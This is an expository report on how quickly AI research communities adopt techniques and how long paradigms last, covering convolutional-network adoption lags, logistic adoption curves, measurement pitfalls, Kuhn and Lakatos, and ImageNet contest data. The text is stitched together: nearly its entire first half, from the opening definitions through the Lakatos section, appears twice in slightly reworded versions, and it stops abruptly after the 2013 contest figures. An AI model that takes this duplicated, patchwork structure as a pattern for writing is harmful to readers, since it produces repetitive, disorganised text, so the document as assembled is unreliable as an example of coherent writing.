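# How fast AI research communities adopt new techniques, and how long their dominant paradigms last

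## What adoption and paradigm mean, and how their timing is measured

Adoption means that researchers and companies start using a new artificial intelligence (AI) technique that others devised, such as a better way to train a system. This sometimes happens within months and sometimes after decades. A paradigm is the approach that most of a field works within, and occasionally one paradigm replaces another. AI researchers once wrote rules by hand for machines to follow, but most now build systems that learn from data.

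Measurements of how long a research community takes to adopt a new technique, or how long a paradigm stays dominant, depend on which events mark the start and end of the period and whose work is counted. For the convolutional network, a well-documented technique, reasonable choices give anything from one year to twenty-four.

Most of the techniques in this report concern neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple computing units, joined by connections with adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, developers run it on examples and gradually adjust the weights so that its outputs come closer to the right ones. The usual procedure, back-propagation, works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers. A large language model, the kind of system behind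 ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then trained further for use. Most large language models use the Transformer, a network design from 2017 that relates every item in its input to every other item.

Researchers compare systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The best-known image-recognition benchmark comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts that an annual contest began in 2010 on a subset of about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Every group trained on the same data and was tested on the same held-out pictures. A system could make five guesses per picture, and its error was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, when the classification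 contest ended, compared with about 5% for a trained person.

### Adoption lag

Adoption means using an idea in one's own research or systems, not just mentioning or citing it. Adoption lag is the time from a starting event to a level of use, both of which the researcher chooses and states.

Adoption time can be measured from when somebody first describes an idea, when somebody first gets it to work, or when a result first persuades people outside the inventors' circle. The endpoint can be when an independent group first uses the technique, when half of a field's new papers use it, or when a company puts it into a product. The earliest starting point suits a study of whether good ideas are neglected, while the appearance of strong evidence suits a study of how quickly a field reacts to it. Both lags are sensible to measure, but comparing one kind with the other is a mistake.

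"First publication" can mean two dates. AI researchers often release a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, usually on the arXiv server, and the conference or journal version follows months later. Suppose a preprint appears in June, the conference paper appears in December, and half the field uses the technique by the next June. The lag is twelve months if measured from the preprint and six if measured from the conference paper. This difference matters little for an idea that takes decades to catch on.

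### Convolutional networks: one technique, several lags

A convolutional network is a neural network designed for images. An ordinary network, with every unit connected to every pixel, would need tens of thousands of weights in its first layer and would have to learn the same stroke or edge separately at each position in the image. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) explains how a convolutional network avoids both problems. Each unit takes its input from a small patch of the image, and all the units in a group share one set of weights, so the group detects the same feature wherever it occurs. Later layers average neighbouring outputs, which makes exact position matter less, and combine simple features into larger ones. Because of the shared weights, the first layer of LeNet-5, the network described in the paper, has only 156 adjustable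 numbers for its 122,304 connections.

The layered arrangement was older than the training method. LeCun and colleagues credited it to Fukushima's Neocognitron, which was designed when no procedure like back-propagation was available to train the whole network towards correct answers. Measuring from the first form of the idea would therefore mean starting with the Neocognitron, and every lag below that begins in 1989 would be longer.

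*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) presented a trained, working network that read isolated digits from zip codes provided by the US Postal Service. It misread 1% of the digits while rejecting about 9% as unreadable. A journal article, *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), stressed that a single network learned the entire operation, from normalised image to final classification.

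Commercial use followed in the 1990s, in a trade with a clear idea of what it would pay for. Banks regarded an automatic cheque reader as worth having once it could read half of all cheques with less than 1% error and pass the rest to human clerks. The 1998 paper describes a reader with LeNet-5 at its core. On 646 machine-printed business cheques it read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%; the previous system had managed 68% correct at the same error rate. Systems integrators ran an independent test in 1995 and found it better than competing commercial readers. The company NCR built it into its products, and several US banks had it in service from June 1996. (How heavily they used it is less certain: the paper gives the volume as millions of cheques per day in two places and millions per month in another.)

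General computer vision, the study of how machines recognise things in ordinary pictures, adopted convolutional networks much later. Six teams entered the classification part of the 2012 ImageNet contest, and only one used a convolutional network. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes that entry, now usually called AlexNet. Its error was 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), calls 2012 a turning point and reports that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks.

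The lags follow by subtraction, in whole years:

| Starting event | To use in banks (1996) | To most ImageNet entries (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Digit-recognition papers, 1989 | 7 | 24 |
| Full description of LeNet-5, 1998 | −2 | 15 |
| Traffic-sign contest win, 2011 | does not apply | 2 |
| ImageNet contest win, 2012 | does not apply | 1 |

The negative number is correct, because banks were using the network two years before the fullest paper on it appeared. A study that dated the technique from that paper would place its adoption by industry before its invention.

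The 2011 row reflects a dispute about when the evidence became convincing. In a review in the journal *Nature*, LeCun and two co-authors wrote that mainstream computer-vision and machine-learning researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 contest. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* calls this misleading. Convolutional networks running on graphics processors had already won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011. By the critique's account, they performed twice as well as people and three times as well as the nearest rival system. Traffic signs are a much narrower task than a thousand categories of photographs, so it is not obvious that the 2011 result should have convinced everyone. Either date is defensible, and the choice between them changes the lag by a factor of two.

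It is harder to decide whether the field in 2013 adopted the same technique that existed in 1989. LeNet-5 had about 60,000 adjustable parameters. The 2012 winner had 60 million, ran on graphics processors, used a newer training method called dropout, and learned from a far larger set of labelled images than the 1989 team had. If the technique is the principle of shared local weights, 24 years is a fair measure of the lag, but if it includes everything that made the principle work on photographs, nobody could have adopted it much before 2011. The 24 years therefore include both neglect and waiting for data and hardware, and the two cannot be separated using the dates alone.

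The date of adoption also depends on which community is measured. According to LeCun and colleagues, by 1998 a large proportion of commercial systems for reading text from images already used some form of neural network trained with back-propagation. The engineers who built these systems adopted neural networks well over a decade before researchers who studied photographs did.

### The adoption curve

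A lag reduces a process of several years to one number. An adoption curve keeps more of it, by plotting the share of a community that uses a technique against time. The curve often has an S shape: slow at first, steep in the middle, flat near the top. The usual formula for that shape is the logistic curve,

s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

where s(t) is the share of users at time t, t0 is the moment when the share reaches one half, and k sets the steepness. The curve rises at the rate k·s·(1 − s), so growth is fastest when users and non-users are equally numerous, and slow when either group is small.

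A standard measure of speed is the time a technique takes to go from 10% to 90% use. To find it, rearrange the formula so that time stands alone. Dividing the share of users by the share of non-users gives

s / (1 − s) = exp(k(t − t0))

and taking logarithms gives

ln(s / (1 − s)) = k(t − t0).

At 10% use the ratio s/(1 − s) is 1/9, and at 90% it is 9. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes t0:

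k(t90 − t10) = ln 9 − ln(1/9) = ln 81

so the time from 10% to 90% is ln(81)/k, or about 4.39/k. Take a technique with k = 1.1 per year that reaches half of a community at the start of 2020. The time from 10% to 90% is 4.39/1.1, or 4.0 years, running from the start of 2018 to the start of 2022. At the midpoint the technique gains users at a rate of k/4, which is 27.5 percentage points a year. Doubling k would cut the four years to two.

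The 10%-to-90% time leaves out everything that happens before a tenth of the community has adopted a technique. Two techniques can have the same k even if one reached 10% a year after publication and the other took twenty years. A claim that AI researchers adopt things quickly could therefore refer to k or to the wait before the curve starts to climb. For convolutional networks in computer vision, the wait was longer than the climb. The formula also assumes that everyone eventually adopts the technique. If a technique suits only 40% of a field's work, the 10% and 90% points have to be calculated as shares of that 40% ceiling, and nobody knows the ceiling until the curve has flattened.

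A logistic curve also never falls, though techniques and models do go out of use. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, studied how scientists used 62 language models and defined two measures that allow for decline. Time to peak is the age at which yearly use is highest. Lifespan is the length of the unbroken period around the peak during which yearly use stays at or above a set fraction of its peak value, normally one half. If 10, 40, 100, 70 and 30 papers use a model in its first five years, it peaks in the third year and has a lifespan of a little over two years, the period during which the yearly figure stays above 50. This rise and fall is compatible with an S-shaped curve, because when the running total of adopters follows an S, the number of new adopters each year rises and then falls.

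### Four ways to miscount

Most large studies of adoption count citations because they are easy to count, but a survey article may cite fifty techniques and use none of them. Trišović tried to separate use from mention by having a language model classify the sentences in which papers cited each model studied. Of the 108,514 citing papers, 22,504 (about 21%) counted as adopters.

When checked against a hand-labelled sample, the classifier wrongly marked 6.0% of background sentences as adoption and caught only 57.6% of genuine cases. Trišović argues that missed cases lower the totals without much changing the shape of each model's curve, which seems right so long as the classifier misses about the same fraction every year. A harder error to correct is that people stop citing a tool once it becomes routine, so a fall in citations may not mean a fall in use.

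Counts of users can also mislead when the size of the field is changing. The ImageNet contest had 24 teams in 2013 and 36 in 2014. A method used by 12 teams in the first year and 15 in the second would have gained three users while its share fell from 50% to 42%. AI has grown so much that the number of users of almost any technique will rise for a while, even if the field is abandoning it. Shares are usually a better measure of adoption, but they depend on the choice of denominator. A speech recognition technique will look like a failure if the denominator is all AI papers.

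Censoring occurs when an event has not happened by the time a study ends, so its timing is unknown. In a study of five techniques, three might have peaked after one, two and three years, while the other two are four and five years old and still gaining users. The three known peaks average two years, but the average for all five will be more than three, because the last two will take more than four and five years to peak. Dropping unfinished cases removes long durations more readily than short ones. The median is less affected, and here it is three years no matter when the last two techniques peak. Trišović had a confirmed peak for 57 of the 62 models and left models that were still rising out of the estimates, so she advises readers to treat the lifespans as lower bounds. A paradigm that is still dominant is also censored, because its age so far is only a minimum for its lifetime.

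Survivorship bias comes from cases that never enter the sample. Suppose ten ideas appeared in 2000, and by 2025 four of them had come into wide use, after two, four, six and eight years. A historian who looks up the origins of today's standard methods will find those four and report an average lag of five years. Someone who had followed all ten from the start would report that 40% came into wide use within 25 years, and that the other six had no lag to average.

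Selecting cases this way can be reasonable. Trišović required at least eight observed sentences of adoption and at least three years of observed use for each model, because a curve cannot be fitted to a single point. The results therefore apply to models that scientists adopted, and do not estimate how likely a new model is to find users. The convolutional network is also a case that eventually succeeded. In 2005 it was a sixteen-year-old idea with a niche in reading cheques and little following in mainstream vision research, and an observer might well have judged it a failure.

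### What makes something a paradigm

The term "paradigm" comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)* describes the core of his account as long stretches of "normal science" alternating with sudden shifts of paradigm. During normal science, researchers accept a common framework and work on the puzzles it supplies. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of research on crowdsourcing, divides Kuhn's account into four phases. A field starts with competing approaches and no shared standards. One approach comes to dominate, and researchers treat results that do not fit as puzzles to solve within it. If enough of these puzzles remain unsolved, confidence in the approach falls and the field enters a crisis. A new paradigm then emerges, for both social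 and empirical reasons.

Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three senses. The broadest is a network of theory, values and goals that guides a scientist's daily work, and the narrowest is an exemplar, a solved problem that everyone in the field takes as a model. Exemplars matter a good deal in AI. Cristianini argues in *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers absorb their assumptions and values largely through success stories, which show which kinds of question and answer are appropriate. When the success stories change, the field's goals and methods change too.

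In AI, a paradigm is the set of shared assumptions, exemplary successes and standard methods that decide which problems a research community works on and what counts as a solution. For example, the expert systems of the 1960s to 1980s were programs that applied rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms, suspect this disease". According to *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, their builders saw the central problem as turning human experts' knowledge into rules, and considered a program successful if it matched an expert's performance. Machine learning began to displace expert systems in the late 1980s and 1990s. Its researchers focused on collecting data and choosing which features of it to feed the machine, and they judged success by how accurate the predictions were. They would have had little interest in a better method for interviewing doctors, which would have been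 an advance for expert systems.

A paradigm is different from a technique or a topic. A technique is a specific method that researchers can add to a system or remove from it. They could stop using dropout tomorrow and still work on the same problems and judge success the same way. A topic is a subject of study, and it can outlive several paradigms. Classifying photographs remained the topic of the ImageNet contest, but the 2010 winner relied on image features that people had designed by hand, and the 2012 winner learned its features from the pictures.

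A fad is a burst of interest that doesn't change a community's problems or standards. While it lasts, it is hard to distinguish from a young paradigm because both produce the same steep rise in papers. If people who don't use an approach still have to compare their results with it, or defend their choice of problem against it, it has probably become more than a fad.

*Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) calls AI "a field without a paradigm", arguing that its researchers shared no accepted definition of intelligence and were free to invent their own questions. It uses a good test, which is whether members of a community recognise the same puzzles as important. Computer vision passed that test soon afterwards, with 36 teams competing on the same images in 2014. The claim is harder to dismiss for AI as a whole in earlier decades. If no single approach organised most of the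 work, then a paradigm lifetime measured for those years describes a subfield and should be labelled as such, with the subfield named.

### Research programmes, and when a lifetime ends

The main alternative to Kuhn's account is the philosopher Imre Lakatos's 1970 account of research programmes. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, summarise it and compare both accounts with machine learning. A research programme has core hypotheses, which its members defend, and auxiliary hypotheses, which connect the core to observation. In Newtonian physics, the core is the three laws of motion, and the auxiliary hypotheses include procedures for measuring mass and velocity. When a prediction fails, scientists attribute the failure to the instruments or the starting conditions and revise those rather than the core.

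Machine-learning researchers behave similarly towards a favoured type of model. When a deep network performs badly, those committed to deep learning adjust its settings, or conclude that it needs more data or computing power. They seldom decide to give up neural networks. But Dotan and Milli also point out that a type of model, unlike a theory, does not consist of hypotheses in any straightforward way. I think it follows fairly directly that no experiment can refute deep learning as one might refute a theory in physics.

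## What adoption and paradigm mean, and how their timing is measured

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, adoption happens when researchers and companies start using a technique that others devised, such as a better way to train a system. This sometimes happens within months and sometimes only after decades. A paradigm is the approach that most of the field works within, and occasionally one paradigm replaces another. AI researchers once wrote rules by hand for machines to follow, but most now build systems that learn from data.

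Measurements of how long a research community takes to adopt a new technique, or how long a paradigm stays dominant, depend on which events mark the start and end and whose work is counted. For the convolutional network, a well-documented technique, reasonable choices give adoption times ranging from one to twenty-four years.

Most of the techniques in this report concern neural networks. A neural network is a program made up of many simple computing units, joined by connections that carry adjustable numbers called weights. Training a network means running it on examples and gradually adjusting the weights so that its outputs come closer to the right ones. Training usually uses back-propagation, which works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers. The Transformer, a network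 design from 2017, relates every item in its input to every other item. Most large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, use this design. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then train them further for use.

Researchers compare systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The best-known one in image recognition comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts, an annual contest began in 2010 on a subset of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Every group trained on the same data and was tested on the same held-out pictures. A system could make five guesses per picture, and its error was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, when the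 classification contest ended, compared with about 5% for a trained person.

### Adoption lag

Adoption means using an idea in one's own research or systems, not just mentioning or citing it. Adoption lag is the time from a stated starting event to a stated level of use, both chosen by whoever measures it.

An adoption lag could start when someone first describes the idea, when someone first gets it to work, or when a result first persuades people outside the inventors' own circle. It could end when an independent group first uses the technique, when half of a field's new papers use it, or when a company puts it into a product. Measuring from the first description helps show whether good ideas are being neglected, while measuring from the first persuasive result shows how quickly a field reacts to strong evidence. Both measures are sensible, but comparing a lag of one kind with a lag of the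 other is a mistake.

"First publication" can mean two dates. AI researchers often release a paper as a preprint before peer review, usually on the arXiv server, and the conference or journal version follows months later. If a preprint appears in June, the conference paper appears in December, and half the field uses the technique by the next June, the lag is twelve months from the preprint or six from the conference paper. That difference would matter little for an idea that takes decades to catch on.

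### Convolutional networks: one technique, several lags

A convolutional network is a neural network designed for images. An ordinary network, with every unit connected to every pixel, would need tens of thousands of weights in its first layer and would have to learn the same stroke or edge separately at each position in the image. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, explained how a convolutional network avoids both problems. Each unit takes its input from a small patch of the image, and all the units in a group share one set of weights, so the group detects the same feature wherever it occurs. Later layers average neighbouring outputs, which makes exact position matter less, and combine simple features into larger ones. Because the weights are shared, the first layer of LeNet-5, the network described in the paper, has 122,304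 connections but only 156 adjustable numbers.

The layered arrangement was older than the training method. LeCun and colleagues traced it to Fukushima's Neocognitron, which was designed when no procedure like back-propagation was available to train the whole network towards correct answers. Measuring from the first form of the idea therefore means starting with the Neocognitron, which would lengthen every lag below that begins in 1989.

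In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a network to recognise isolated digits from zip codes provided by the US Postal Service. They reported that it had an error rate of 1% while rejecting about 9% of the digits. The journal article *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989) stressed that a single network learned the entire operation, from the normalised image to the final classification.

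Commercial use followed in the 1990s, in a trade with a clear idea of what it would pay for. Banks regarded an automatic cheque reader as worth having once it could read half of all cheques with less than 1% error and pass the rest to human operators. The 1998 paper describes a reader with LeNet-5 at its core. On 646 machine-printed business cheques it read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%; the previous system had managed 68% correct at the same error rate. Systems integrators ran an independent test in 1995 and found it better than competing commercial readers. The company NCR built it into its products, and several US banks had it in service from June 1996. (How heavily they used it is less certain: the paper gives the volume as millions of cheques per day in two places and millions per month in another.)

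General computer vision, the study of how machines recognise things in ordinary pictures, came much later. Six teams entered the classification part of the 2012 ImageNet contest, and only one used a convolutional network. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described that entry, now usually called AlexNet, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Its error was 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, describes 2012 as a turning point and reports that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks.

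The lags follow by subtraction, in whole years:

| Starting event | To use in banks (1996) | To most ImageNet entries (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Digit-recognition papers, 1989 | 7 | 24 |
| Full description of LeNet-5, 1998 | −2 | 15 |
| Traffic-sign contest win, 2011 | does not apply | 2 |
| ImageNet contest win, 2012 | does not apply | 1 |

The negative number is correct. Banks were using the network two years before the publication of the paper that describes it most fully, so dating the technique from that paper would place its adoption by industry before its invention.

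The 2011 row reflects a dispute about when the evidence became convincing. In a *Nature* review, LeCun and two co-authors wrote that mainstream computer-vision and machine-learning researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 contest. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* calls this misleading because convolutional networks running on graphics processors had already won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011. By the critique's account, they performed twice as well as people and three times as well as the nearest rival system. Recognizing traffic signs is a much narrower task than sorting photographs into a thousand categories, as the 2012 contest required, so it is not obvious that the 2011 result should have convinced everyone. Either date is defensible, and the choice between them changes the measured lag by a factor of two.

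It is harder to decide whether the field in 2013 adopted the same technique that existed in 1989. LeNet-5 had about 60,000 adjustable parameters. The 2012 winner had 60 million, ran on graphics processors, used a newer training method called dropout, and learned from more than a million labelled photographs. If the technique is the principle of shared local weights, then 24 years is a fair measure of the lag. If it is the full combination that made the principle work on photographs, then nobody could have adopted it much before 2011. The 24 years therefore include both neglect and waiting for data and hardware, and the dates alone don't show how much of each.

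The date of adoption also depends on which community is measured. By 1998, according to LeCun and colleagues, a large proportion of commercial systems for reading text from images used some form of neural network trained with back-propagation. Engineers working on document reading had adopted neural networks well over a decade before most researchers who studied photographs did.

### The adoption curve

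A lag reduces a process of several years to one number. An adoption curve keeps more of it, by plotting the share of a community that uses a technique against time. The curve often has an S shape: slow at first, steep in the middle, flat near the top. The usual formula for that shape is the logistic curve,

s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

where s(t) is the share of users at time t, t0 is the moment when the share reaches one half, and k sets the steepness. The curve rises at the rate k·s·(1 − s), so growth is fastest when users and non-users are equally numerous, and slow when either group is small.

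A standard measure of speed is the time a technique takes to go from 10% to 90% use. To find it, divide the share of users by the share of non-users, which gives

s / (1 − s) = exp(k(t − t0))

and take logarithms:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = k(t − t0).

At 10% use the ratio s/(1 − s) is 1/9, and at 90% it is 9. Subtracting the equation for 10% from the equation for 90% removes t0:

k(t90 − t10) = ln 9 − ln(1/9) = ln 81

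so the time from 10% to 90% is ln(81)/k, or about 4.39/k. Take a technique with k = 1.1 per year that reaches half of a community at the start of 2020. The time from 10% to 90% is 4.39/1.1, or 4.0 years, running from the start of 2018 to the start of 2022. At the midpoint the technique gains users at a rate of k/4, which is 27.5 percentage points a year. Doubling k would cut the four years to two.

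The 10%-to-90% time leaves out everything that happens before a tenth of the community has adopted a technique. Two techniques can have the same k even if one reaches 10% a year after publication and the other takes twenty years. A claim that AI researchers adopt things quickly could therefore refer to k or to the wait before the curve starts to climb. For convolutional networks in computer vision, that wait made up most of the adoption time. The formula also assumes that everyone eventually adopts the technique. If it suits only 40% of a field's work, the percentages have to be calculated relative to that ceiling, which nobody knows until the curve has flattened.

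A logistic curve never falls, but techniques and models do go out of use. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, studied how scientists used 62 language models and defined two measures that allow for decline. Time to peak is the age at which yearly use is highest. Lifespan is the length of the unbroken period around the peak when use stays at or above a set fraction of the peak, normally half. If 10, 40, 100, 70 and 30 papers use a model in its first five years, its use peaks in the third year and its lifespan, the time spent at or above 50 papers a year, is a little over two years. This rise and fall is compatible with an S-shaped curve if the S shows the running total of adopters, because the number of new adopters each year then rises and falls.

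### Four ways to miscount

Many studies measure adoption by citations, which are easy to count. But a survey article may cite many techniques without using any. Trišović tried to distinguish papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it by having a language model classify the sentences containing the citations. Of the 108,514 citing papers, 22,504 (about 21%) counted as adopters.

On a hand-labelled sample, the classifier caught only 57.6% of genuine cases of adoption and wrongly marked 6.0% of background sentences as adoption. Trišović argues that missed cases lower the totals without much changing the shape of each model's curve, which seems right so long as the classifier misses about the same fraction every year. A harder error to correct is that people may stop citing a tool once it becomes routine, so its citations can fall even if its use does not.

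Counting users can also mislead when the size of the field is changing. The ImageNet contest had 24 teams in 2013 and 36 in 2014. A method used by 12 teams in 2013 and 15 in 2014 would have gained three users while its share fell from 50% to 42%. In a field that grows this fast, a technique's user count can rise for years while most researchers are moving away from it. Shares are usually the better measure of adoption, but they need a sensible denominator. A technique for recognising speech will look like a failure if the denominator is all AI papers.

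Data are censored when a study ends before the event it is measuring has happened. Suppose a study follows five techniques. Three reached their peak after one, two and three years, and the other two are four and five years old and still gaining users. The three known peaks average two years, but the true average for all five is more than three, because the two left out are the slowest. Censoring affects the median less, which in this example is three years no matter when the last two techniques peak. Trišović found a confirmed peak for 57 of the 62 models, excluded models that were still rising from the estimates, and so advises readers to treat the lifespans as lower bounds. The age of a paradigm that is still dominant is likewise only a minimum for its lifetime.

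Survivorship bias arises when some cases never enter the sample. Suppose ten ideas appeared in 2000, and by 2025 four of them had come into wide use, after two, four, six and eight years. A historian who looks up the origins of today's standard methods will find only those four and report an average lag of five years. Someone who had followed all ten from the start would report that four came into wide use within 25 years and the other six did not, so those six have no lag to include in an average.

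Selection of this kind can be reasonable. Trišović required at least eight observed sentences of adoption and at least three years of observed use for each model, because fitting a curve takes more than one data point. The results therefore apply to models that scientists took up, and don't estimate how likely a new model is to find users. The convolutional network is also a technique that eventually succeeded. In 2005 the idea was sixteen years old and had a niche in reading cheques but little following in mainstream vision research, so an observer might well have judged it a failure.

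### What makes something a paradigm

The term "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)* describes a history in which paradigm shifts interrupt long periods of "normal science". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that during those periods scientists keep to a paradigm, which supplies them with puzzles to solve.

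*Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of research on crowdsourcing, describes Kuhn's full sequence in four phases. A field starts with competing approaches and no shared standards. One approach comes to dominate, and researchers try to explain conflicting results within it. If enough of those results remain unexplained, researchers lose confidence in the approach and the field enters a crisis. A new paradigm then emerges, for partly social and partly empirical reasons.

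The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three senses in which Kuhn used the word "paradigm". The broadest is a network of theory, values and goals that guides a scientist's daily work. The narrowest is an exemplar, a solved problem that everyone in the field takes as a model. Exemplars matter a good deal in AI. Cristianini argues in *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers often pass on their assumptions and values implicitly, through success stories that show what kinds of question and answer are appropriate. The field's goals and methods change when these stories change.

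In AI, a paradigm is the set of shared assumptions, exemplary successes and standard methods that determine which problems a research community works on and what counts as a solution. The expert systems of the 1960s to 1980s, for example, were programs that applied rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms, suspect this disease". *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* describes how their builders struggled most with turning human experts' knowledge into rules, and took matching an expert's performance as success. Under machine learning, which began to displace expert systems in the late 1980s and 1990s, researchers were concerned with collecting data and choosing which of its features to use, and success meant accurate prediction. A better method for interviewing doctors would therefore have mattered much less to a machine-learning researcher than to someone building an expert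 system.

This distinguishes paradigms from techniques and topics. A technique is a specific method that researchers can add to a system or remove from it. They could stop using dropout tomorrow and still work on the same problems and judge success the same way. A topic is a subject of study, which can outlive several paradigms. The ImageNet contest included classifying photographs throughout, but the 2010 winner relied on hand-designed image features, while the 2012 winner learned its features from the pictures.

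Fads are harder to distinguish from young paradigms, because both produce a steep rise in papers. A fad is a burst of interest that leaves a community's problems and standards unchanged. If researchers who do not use an approach have to compare their results with it, or defend their choice of problem against it, it has probably become more than a fad.

Not everyone accepts that AI has had a paradigm. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) calls AI "a field without a paradigm" because its researchers shared no accepted definition of intelligence and were free to define their own questions. This argument rests on a good test, which is whether the members of a community recognise the same puzzles as important. Computer vision seems to have passed it soon afterwards, with 36 teams competing in the same contest in 2014. The objection is harder to dismiss for AI as a whole in earlier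 decades. If no single approach organised most of the work, then a paradigm lifetime measured for those years describes a subfield and should be labelled with that subfield's name.

### Research programmes, and when a lifetime ends

The main alternative to Kuhn's account is the philosopher Imre Lakatos's 1970 account of research programmes. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) compares both accounts with machine learning. A research programme has core hypotheses, which its members defend, and auxiliary hypotheses, which connect the core to observation. In Newtonian physics, the core is the three laws of motion, and the auxiliaries include procedures for measuring mass and velocity. When a prediction fails, scientists can keep the core hypotheses by blaming the instruments or the starting conditions.

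Machine-learning researchers treat a favoured type of model in a similar way. When a deep network performs badly, researchers committed to deep learning keep the network and adjust its settings, or argue that it needs more data or computing power. But Dotan and Milli also point out that a type of model, unlike a theory, does not consist of hypotheses in any straightforward way. An experiment can, at least in principle, refute a theory in physics, but it is hard to see what it would mean to refute deep learning. This suggests that an approach in AI ends when researchers find something they prefer to work on.

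Kuhn's and Lakatos's accounts lead to different ways of measuring how long an approach lasts. In Kuhn's, a mature field works within one paradigm at a time, so each paradigm has a fairly definite beginning and end. In Lakatos's, several programmes compete at once, and one that has lost most of its followers can recover. Neural networks attracted wide interest in the 1980s, became a minority pursuit in the 1990s and 2000s, and came back after 2012. They have one long history as a research programme, with a period of low interest in the middle, but as a paradigm in computer vision they began around 2013. Both terms are therefore useful. A research programme is a line of work organised around one theory or method, and it is smaller than a paradigm and often competes with other programmes inside it.

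A paradigm's lifetime is the time during which it guides more of a community's work than any rival, by a stated measure such as the share of papers at a leading conference or the share of systems in commercial use. The old approach doesn't have to vanish for its lifetime to end, and it rarely does vanish; people still use and teach Newtonian physics. The measured lifetime can also depend on the rule for the end point. Suppose a paradigm's share of a conference's papers peaked at 80% and is now 42%, while a rival has 50%. Its lifetime is over by the definition above, but not by the half-of-peak rule that Trišović applied to language models, because 42% is more than half of 80%.

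### Paradigms inside paradigms

Even people who agree on the definition divide AI's history differently. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* lists four successive paradigms: expert systems, machine learning, deep learning, and the general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides the history into a symbolic paradigm, which represented knowledge in explicit rules, and a paradigm of learning from data, which includes classical statistics and neural networks. It also treats neural networks as a paradigm in their own right, which is untidy but accurate, because each of these approaches sits inside a larger one.

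Developers of current language models use four layers of technique, each nested within the one before. The broadest is learning from data, which began to displace hand-written rules in the late 1980s and 1990s. The next is deep learning, which took over computer vision after 2012, followed by the Transformer, which dates from 2017. The narrowest is a particular training recipe, for example text prediction followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, prefer. That recipe reached the public with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. In October 2026, the four layers are roughly thirty or more, fourteen, at most nine, and about four years old, and none has clearly ended.

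How long a paradigm lasts depends on the level at which it is defined. Two researchers can agree on the facts even if one says AI's paradigm is more than thirty years old and the other says it is four. If a different kind of neural network replaced the Transformer next year, that would end the Transformer's lifetime but not deep learning's. The common claim that a ruling theory lasts two to ten years could be true of training recipes and false of learning from data, so nobody can test it without knowing which level it refers to.

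## How quickly new techniques spread through research papers

Contests give an unusually clear record of how fast researchers change their methods, because the organisers list every team and its approach each year. In the ImageNet contest, convolutional networks went from one team in six in 2012 to the vast majority of entries in 2013 and almost all teams in 2014. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* gives no exact count for 2013 or 2014, so the estimated speed of adoption depends on what share "vast majority" means. If it means 85%, the logistic formula gives 1.3 years for use to rise from 10% to 90%. The estimate is 1.6 years if it means 75% and about one year if it means 95%.

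The share rose mainly because new teams arrived with convolutional networks, and much less because the losing teams of 2012 switched to them. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and only two of them, from Oxford and Amsterdam, had entered under the same name in 2012. A group from Tokyo returned under a new name. The Oxford group did switch. It came third in 2012 with hand-designed features, at 27.0% error, and in 2014 it won the task of locating a single object with networks up to 19 layers deep.

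At the next contest, in 2013, nine of the 18 teams that entered the classification task had a lower error than the 2012 winner's 16.4%, and one of them was a consultant working alone. The best team's error was 11.7%, and the 2014 winner's was 6.7%.

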